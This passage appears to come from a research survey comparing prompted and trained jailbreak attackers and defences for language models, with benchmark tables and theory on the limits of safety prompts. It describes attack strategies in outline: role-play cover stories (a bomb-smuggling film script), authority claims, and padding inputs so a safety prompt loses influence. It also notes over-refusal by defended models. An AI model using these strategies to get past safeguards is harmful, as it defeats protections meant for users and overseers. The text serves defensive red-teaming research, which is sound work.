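AutoPI's results fit the exploration argument. On AgentDojo, the seed was a strong attack written for that benchmark, and rewriting it worked far better than starting from the catalogue of general descriptions. On IPI Arena, the same seed broke no scenarios by itself, and rewriting it worked worse than starting from the catalogue. A prompted attacker can refine an attack effectively, but it needs a good one to start from.

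The ranking changes if a developer wants to find different kinds of failure. AutoPI's catalogue strategy succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 21 for the trained attacker and 20 for rewriting the seed. Over 99% of the trained attacker's successes included a claim of authority. Tava measured a similar narrowing in attackers trained only for success. AutoPI has an advantage on this measure because it works through the same catalogue that defines the techniques. But the model that labelled the techniques did not know which attacker had written each text, and AutoPI still led when the attackers were compared on equal numbers of successes.

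A cleaner experiment would use the same attacker model and procedure and vary only whether the weights change. *Red-TTT* (2026) does this by updating a jailbreak attacker's weights between rounds and comparing it with a frozen copy that has the same instructions and number of queries. In its simplest version, though, the frozen copy gets no feedback from the target, so the experiment compares training with repetition. To settle whether a prompted attacker can replace a trained one, the experiment would need a frozen copy that reflects on its failures.

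### Whether stronger models narrow the gap

In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) accept that an in-context attacker such as FLIRT can adjust to the target's replies, but argue that its own abilities do not keep developing. Their system trains an attacker, a defender and a judge in turn. Over 16 iterations, the success rate of its 14-billion-parameter attacker rose from 22% to 68% against Qwen3-8B, and from 13% to 32% against a version of the same model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning.

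These results show that training improved the attacker, but the study includes no attacker that adapts in context, so the objection remains untested. An attacker can also stop developing while its weights are still being updated. When Tan and colleagues removed both the evolving opponents and the penalty for repetition, the attacker fell back on fixed templates. It succeeded 98% of the time against one weak model and less than 3% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B.

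The usual reply is that a prompted attacker improves whenever its operator switches to a better model. FLIRT used a small model from 2021, whereas GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers with a single untested attack. Agrawal and colleagues credit GEPA's success partly to newer models being better at following instructions and reflecting on mistakes. Stored strategies also help because the new model can start with what the old one learned. REPRO's results with a small open model suggest that a good search procedure can partly compensate for a less capable model.

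Nobody appears to have measured whether the gap between prompted and trained attackers shrinks as models improve. AutoDAN-Turbo gained little from a much larger attacker, and more capable models may refuse to act as attackers more often. A better model is also a better starting point for training. OpenAI compared a prompted GPT-5.5 with GPT-Red, which was trained from GPT-5.5, and GPT-Red solved tasks on which the prompted model had stalled.

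## Whether a prompted defence can replace a trained one

A defence fails if even one attack gets through. A prompted defence can replace a trained one if the target model already recognises harmful requests and follows rules about them. Longer instructions have helped little when the target doesn't already do this, and the operator then needs either training or a stronger model to check requests. Several recent systems combine a prompted part with a trained one.

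### What a defensive prompt can do

A safety-trained model may fail to refuse a jailbreak even though it is able to. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) gives an example from EvoSafety, a system that can place a one-sentence warning before a request. An attacker asked for a film script about getting a bomb through airport security. The target model wrote the script when the warning told it not to help anyone bypass security and to write a fictional scenario instead. It refused when the warning said that the request resembled known role-play jailbreaks and ordered it to refuse. Its weights were the same in both cases, so it already had the ability to refuse. The direct order may have mattered more than the mention of role-play.

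Self-Evolving Defense (SED) presumably relies on the same ability, since it stopped most attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without changing the target's weights.

Prompted defences also have practical advantages. An operator can write a rule within minutes of seeing a new attack. People can read the rule, disagree with it and delete it, which they can't do with a change spread over billions of weights. They can also reuse it with another model, though AEGIS's prompt lost most of its value on weaker models.

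### What a prompt cannot change

Most language models are transformers, which process text through layers of attention. In an attention layer, each position in the text takes in information from the positions it can read, in proportion to a set of scores. If *sᵢⱼ* is the score that position *i* gives to position *j*, the share of attention is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) examined what a prompt can change in this process in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* A prompt adds positions of its own, so the sum in the denominator grows. Every share that belonged to the original text then shrinks by the same factor, and the ratios between those shares stay the same. The layer's new output is

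$$o_i'=(1-m_i)\,o_i+\sum_p a_{ip}v_p,$$

where *oᵢ* is the output without the prompt, *mᵢ* the total share of attention that the prompt takes, and *vₚ* the information at prompt position *p*.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompting can't teach a model a task that requires new attention patterns. Suppose a model gives 60% of its attention to a cover story and 20% to the harmful request inside it. A safety prompt that takes half of all the attention reduces these shares to 30% and 10%, so the story still gets three times as much attention as the request. The prompt can bias the output towards refusal, but only training can shift attention from the story to the request.

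The argument is exact for one layer with fixed inputs. But in a deep model, the prompt changes the first layer's output, which changes the attention scores in the second, so attention patterns can shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) measured such shifts and found that they grew with the length of the prompt. The paper rejects fixed attention patterns as the reason for the poor performance of prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors instead of words before the input. The proof also doesn't show that spotting disguised harm requires a new attention pattern. A large model that correctly labels a jailbreak when asked probably doesn't need one.

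*PrefixMemory-Tuning* points to another limit that may matter more for defence. When the input is long compared with the prompt, *mᵢ* is small and the prompt has little influence. An attacker can therefore dilute a safety prompt by adding text to the input. The operator can respond by lengthening the prompt, but a longer prompt also takes attention away from honest users' requests.

Pretraining also limits what a prompt can do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a model trained to predict tosses of coins that could have any bias. A prompt of past tosses can make it predict as if a coin lands heads 70% of the time. But no prompt can make it predict optimally for a coin known to have one of two biases, because past tosses leave the model with a single range of likely biases and this task requires two separate possibilities. Weight updates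 are more flexible because they can change how the model uses the evidence.

Some proofs concern soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that training adjusts directly. Every text prompt corresponds to one such list, so any limit that holds for all soft prompts also holds for text. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for a one-layer transformer, there can be two examples with a word in common for which no soft prompt produces both correct outputs. Safety prompts often have to separate harmful and harmless requests that share wording, although a deep model has more ways to tell them apart. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a proof by Meyer and colleagues that the amount a transformer can memorise through a soft prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. A defence made of special cases therefore has to get longer as cases are added,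 while a general rule can use what the weights already contain.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves further limits on prompts written in ordinary text. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Prompts that are very short compared with the task add little, while very long ones can make the model give the same answer to different questions. Results on a set of examples carry over to new cases only if the number of examples exceeds the prompt's length, ignoring some small factors.

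Taken literally, this last condition rules out AEGIS's detection prompt, which has about 150 tokens and came from 40 training essays, yet the prompt caught most of the students' injections. The real risk of overfitting is probably lower than the bound suggests, because the bound covers prompts chosen from all possible strings, while a language model proposes a much smaller set of sensible instructions. A prompt full of file paths and other case notes is closer to the situation the bound describes.

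### Why a long enough attack can succeed

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analyse the contest between a safety prompt and an attack in the same context. They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved source of text, ℙ₋, and a well-behaved one, ℙ₊:

$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here *α* is the weight of the ill-behaved source before the model reads anything. After it reads a text *s*, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the ill-behaved source will produce what follows:

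$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}$$

Text that resembles the ill-behaved source raises these odds. Wolf and colleagues assume that each new sentence from that source raises the log-odds by more than a fixed amount *β* on average. Under this assumption, enough sentences will overcome any starting value of *α* above zero.

Suppose *α* is one in a million, so the log odds of the ill-behaved source start at −13.8, and each sentence adds 1. The odds are about even after 14 sentences, and after 19 the ill-behaved source has more than 99% of the weight. If a safety prompt lowers the starting log odds by 10, the attacker then needs ten more sentences. Wolf and colleagues therefore call such a prompt a "finite guardrail". Their proof for this case also assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable after any text that ends in an ill-behaved sentence, and that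 there is a limit to how strongly new text can favour one source over the other.

The same argument applies to trained models. In this example, if safety training lowers *α* from one in a million to one in a trillion, the attacker needs only 14 more sentences. Wolf and colleagues also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback increases *β*, which would make successful attacks shorter. Their theorem therefore gives no general reason to prefer training to prompting.

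How far the result applies to current systems depends mainly on *β*. The experiments used early LLaMA models, on which the predicted kind of attack worked. A newer model might learn to treat a long run of ill-behaved text as a sign of an attack, so that each extra sentence makes a refusal more likely. The assumption would then fail. A limited context window gives less protection, since 19 sentences fit easily into any modern one.

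The theorem also concerns only what the model writes, so it doesn't apply to a separate filter that blocks the message. If that filter is itself a prompted model, it reads the attacker's text alongside its own instructions, and the text might override them. A program that prevents an agent from sending money doesn't have this weakness.

### A small trained defender with a growing memory

EvoSafety comes closest to testing training and in-context adaptation together. Its defender is a three-billion-parameter Llama model that reads each request alongside the two most similar attacks from a memory, then writes a one-sentence prefix. In steering mode, the system places this prefix before the request and passes both to the target. In filtering mode, the system blocks the request if the prefix begins with a word such as "Warning" and allows it if the prefix begins with "Please provide".

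Zhang and colleagues trained the defender and a seven-billion-parameter attacker by reinforcement learning in four alternating rounds, while the target's weights stayed fixed. They rewarded the defender for its performance on both attacks and harmless maths problems, because training on attacks alone could teach it to refuse everything. After training, the operator can add new attacks to the memory without changing any weights.

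The table shows attack success rates averaged over the targets Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. For filtering mode, it shows the share of attacks that the filter let through.

| Defence | New attack method | Methods used in training | EvoSafety's own attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of refusals in the prompt (ICD) | 32.9% | 11.2% | 40.4% |
| Retrieved safety examples (SCR) | 34.3% | 18.3% | 25.7% |
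| Trained target (TriPlay-RL) | 26.1% | 17.7% | 16.0% |
| EvoSafety, steering | 18.1% | 6.5% | 10.3% |
| EvoSafety, steering, memory expanded | 12.2% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| EvoSafety, filtering | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| EvoSafety, filtering, memory expanded | 0.02% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In filtering mode, EvoSafety stopped 99.61% of attacks on average, compared with 85.48% for Qwen3Guard, a trained filter with eight billion parameters. Expanding EvoSafety's memory raised its average to 99.99%, but there was little room for improvement. The effect of memory is easier to see in steering mode, where expansion lowered the average attack success rate from 11.6% to 9.2%. Much of that drop came from one pairing, the new attack method on Qwen3-4B, where the rate fell from 14.8% to 4.3%. The added prompts seem to have come from the attacks under test, so the defender may have improved only by recognising attacks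 that recurred.

Memory mattered more during training. A defender trained without retrieval let through 12.8% of the familiar attacks instead of 6.5%. When Zhang and colleagues later introduced a set of new attack methods, further training cut their average success rate in steering mode from 7.4% to 1.8%, and expanding the memory then cut it to 1.2%. They did not test memory expansion alone against the new attacks, so it could have achieved part of the first drop without further training.

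These results give little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker that adapts to the finished system. The test attacks had already beaten the undefended target, and nobody revised them after the defence blocked them. The harmless tests were also easy. The filter wrongly blocked none of the maths problems and 0.5% of the exam questions, but few of these sound dangerous, and the harmless training examples came from the same two collections. A test on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, would show whether the high defence rate comes with over-refusal.

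One example in the paper's appendix suggests why the small defender needed training. When the untrained three-billion-parameter model was given a maths question about buying notebooks for children alongside two stored jailbreaks, it refused as if the question were about buying a child. The untrained 70-billion-parameter model wrote a suitable prefix from the same instructions. Zhang and colleagues then trained the small model to imitate the large one's prefixes before starting reinforcement learning. A strong model may therefore need only prompting to do this task, though they didn't test the 70-billion-parameter model as a defender.

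### Prompting the attacker and training the defence

DARWIN and CEMMA keep the attacker's weights fixed but train the defence on the attacks the attacker finds. This suits a developer who wants varied attacks but needs a defence that takes little compute to run.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker a pool of strategies collected from public sources. A model combines and rewrites these strategies, and a new one joins the pool only if it is unlike the others and beats a test model often enough. When an attack fails, the attacker applies another strategy on top of the first. It chooses the next strategy using a table of which ones have tended to work after others. With 200 strategies and up to three steps, there are about eight million possible sequences.

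The defence, DARWIN-Guard, is a Qwen3Guard filter trained further on these attacks. Qi and colleagues also disguise harmless requests with the same strategies and train the filter to let them through, because it could otherwise learn to treat all elaborate wording as harmful. Membrane uses harmless counterparts for the same purpose, but stores what it learns as text.

DARWIN-Guard caught 95.0% of unsafe prompts on average across nine benchmarks and let through nearly all harmless prompts on six others. It also did best on two over-refusal benchmarks. However, an attacker that keeps revising its prompts could do much better than the fixed prompts in these benchmarks. The prompted attacker beat the published defenders from two earlier systems, LSA and MAGIC, more than 92% of the time, although both systems had fine-tuned those defenders against evolving attackers. Training a defender in repeated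 rounds therefore does not guarantee security against an attacker that wasn't part of the training.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare a defensive prompt with training on the same target, a rare comparison, in *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (CEMMA). They study models that read images as well as text. Their prompted attacker leaves the image unchanged and evolves the accompanying question. It can paraphrase a question, transfer the structure of a successful attack to a failed one, or work out how a success differs from a failure and apply that difference elsewhere. After each generation, Shi and colleagues fine-tune the target on the successful attacks, paired with refusals, and on a much larger set of harmless conversations.

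The table compares this with AdaShield, a defensive system prompt, and with ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of attacks. The target was Qwen3-VL-8B, and the attacks came from outside the training set.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Defensive prompt | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| Fine-tuning on fixed attacks | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning on fixed attacks, with prompt | 1.3% | 40.0% |
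| CEMMA | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| CEMMA with prompt | 1.3% | 7.5% |

The prompt stopped as many attacks as CEMMA's training, but the prompted target refused a fifth of the harmless requests, while the trained target refused none. The percentages suggest a test of about 80 attacks and 40 harmless requests, so a fifth is about eight refusals, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. CEMMA's lead over ordinary fine-tuning is less certain because it amounts to about four attacks.

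The comparison favours training in one respect, because CEMMA's training data included harmless conversations from the same collection as the harmless test, while nobody revised the prompt in response to its mistakes. A prompt evolved with feedback on false alarms, like AEGIS's, might have refused fewer harmless requests. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the table doesn't show which defence would last longer against an attacker that adapts.

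### Updating a rewriter during an attack

In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) ran adaptive attacks against both prompted and trained defences. Their own defence is a small model, with at most 410 million parameters, that rewrites every request before it reaches the target model. They first trained it to recover the plain harmful request from its disguised form. They then used reinforcement learning to reward rewrites that led the target to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well.

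The rewriter keeps training while in use. Whenever the target refuses a request, the system treats the request as harmful and updates the rewriter to make such refusals more likely. SED, by contrast, learns only from attacks that succeed. Learning from refusals makes sense against attackers such as PAIR, because the updates can strengthen the defence before a revised prompt works.

A long series of similar prompts could push the rewriter too far in one direction. Kaneko and colleagues therefore shrink the part of each update that points the same way as recent updates to 1% of its size and leave the rest unchanged. Without this step, attack success on Llama 3 rose by 10.9 points.

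The strongest competing prompted defences were Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP), a safety text optimised by a genetic algorithm, and Prompt Restoration, in which GPT-4 infers the original request from the target's draft reply. The table shows average attack success, judged by Llama Guard, across four attacks on GPT-4o-mini and five on the other targets. Each attack ran against the defended model.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | OLMo 2 13B | Llama 3 70B |
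|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 84% | 94% |
| Optimised safety text (DPP) | 54% | 65% | 68% |
| Prompted rewriter (Prompt Restoration) | 53% | 61% | 63% |
| Trained rewriter, no updates in use | 43% | 54% | 55% |
| Trained rewriter, updated in use | 28% | 35% | 32% |

The trained rewriter beat both prompted defences on average, even when it wasn't updated during use. It also beat GPT-4, a far larger model, at a similar rewriting task, so its advantage over DPP doesn't come only from rewriting the attack instead of adding text to it. Against one attack, AutoDAN, DPP did slightly better than the non-updated rewriter on two of the three targets. Updating the rewriter during use stopped another 15 to 23 of every 100 attacks from succeeding, a larger gain than the non-updated rewriter's lead over the better prompted defence.

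But neither prompted defence learned during the attack. A system such as SED, which adds rules as attacks arrive, would have been a fairer comparison for the updated rewriter. On harmless prompts, the target's answers improved slightly when compared with reference answers, but the test did not count refusals. The system treats every refusal as correct, so if the target wrongly refuses a harmless question, the update makes the same mistake more likely. To counteract this, the system also replays harmless examples from training.

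### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares an evolved system prompt with a fine-tuned copy of the same target under the same adaptive attack. CEMMA used a single target, but its attacks were fixed. Kaneko and colleagues used adaptive attacks but never fine-tuned the target. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on both prompted and trained defences, but the attacks on jailbreak defences almost always succeeded against both kinds, so the results don't show which kind is stronger.

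GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training included GPT-Red's attacks, usually resists one that worked on GPT-5.1. This is the best evidence for training at scale, but OpenAI did not report how much a system prompt alone would have helped.

### Choosing prompting, training or both

The operator should first run a short test of whether the target can use a good rule. The operator writes a correct rule by hand against an attack that works, then runs the attack again with the rule in the prompt, along with some similar harmless requests. If the target now refuses the attack and still answers the harmless requests, it lacked only the rule, and prompting can supply others like it. If the attack still works, the target probably can't use such rules well, as with Mistral in ICAG, and a longer list is unlikely to help.

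The result of this test, together with access to the weights, urgency and request volume, leads to the following choices.

| Situation | Choice |
|---|---|
| A new attack is spreading now | Add a rule or memory entry at once, and save the attacks for later training |
| The target follows good rules, and volume is below break-even | Prompting |
| The target doesn't follow them, and its weights are closed | A separate filter, either trained or run by prompting a stronger model |
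| The target doesn't follow them, and its weights are open | Training on attacks and disguised harmless requests |
| Volume is above break-even, and the target will stay in use | Training, with a small prompt or memory for new attacks |

An operator can't train a target model whose weights are closed, but can still train a filter or rewriter to sit in front of it, as both EvoSafety and Kaneko and colleagues did. The operator has to calculate the break-even volume from the actual training cost and caching discount. A service whose traffic exceeds that volume can use its prompted defence to produce training examples for a smaller model, much as EvoSafety's small defender learned from a larger one.

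Adding a prompted defence to a trained one may add little protection. In CEMMA's test, adding the defensive prompt to the trained model stopped about one more attack in 80 but caused three more refusals in 40 harmless requests. Operators should add a prompt only for attacks that the training missed, and remove each prompted rule once later training makes it unnecessary.
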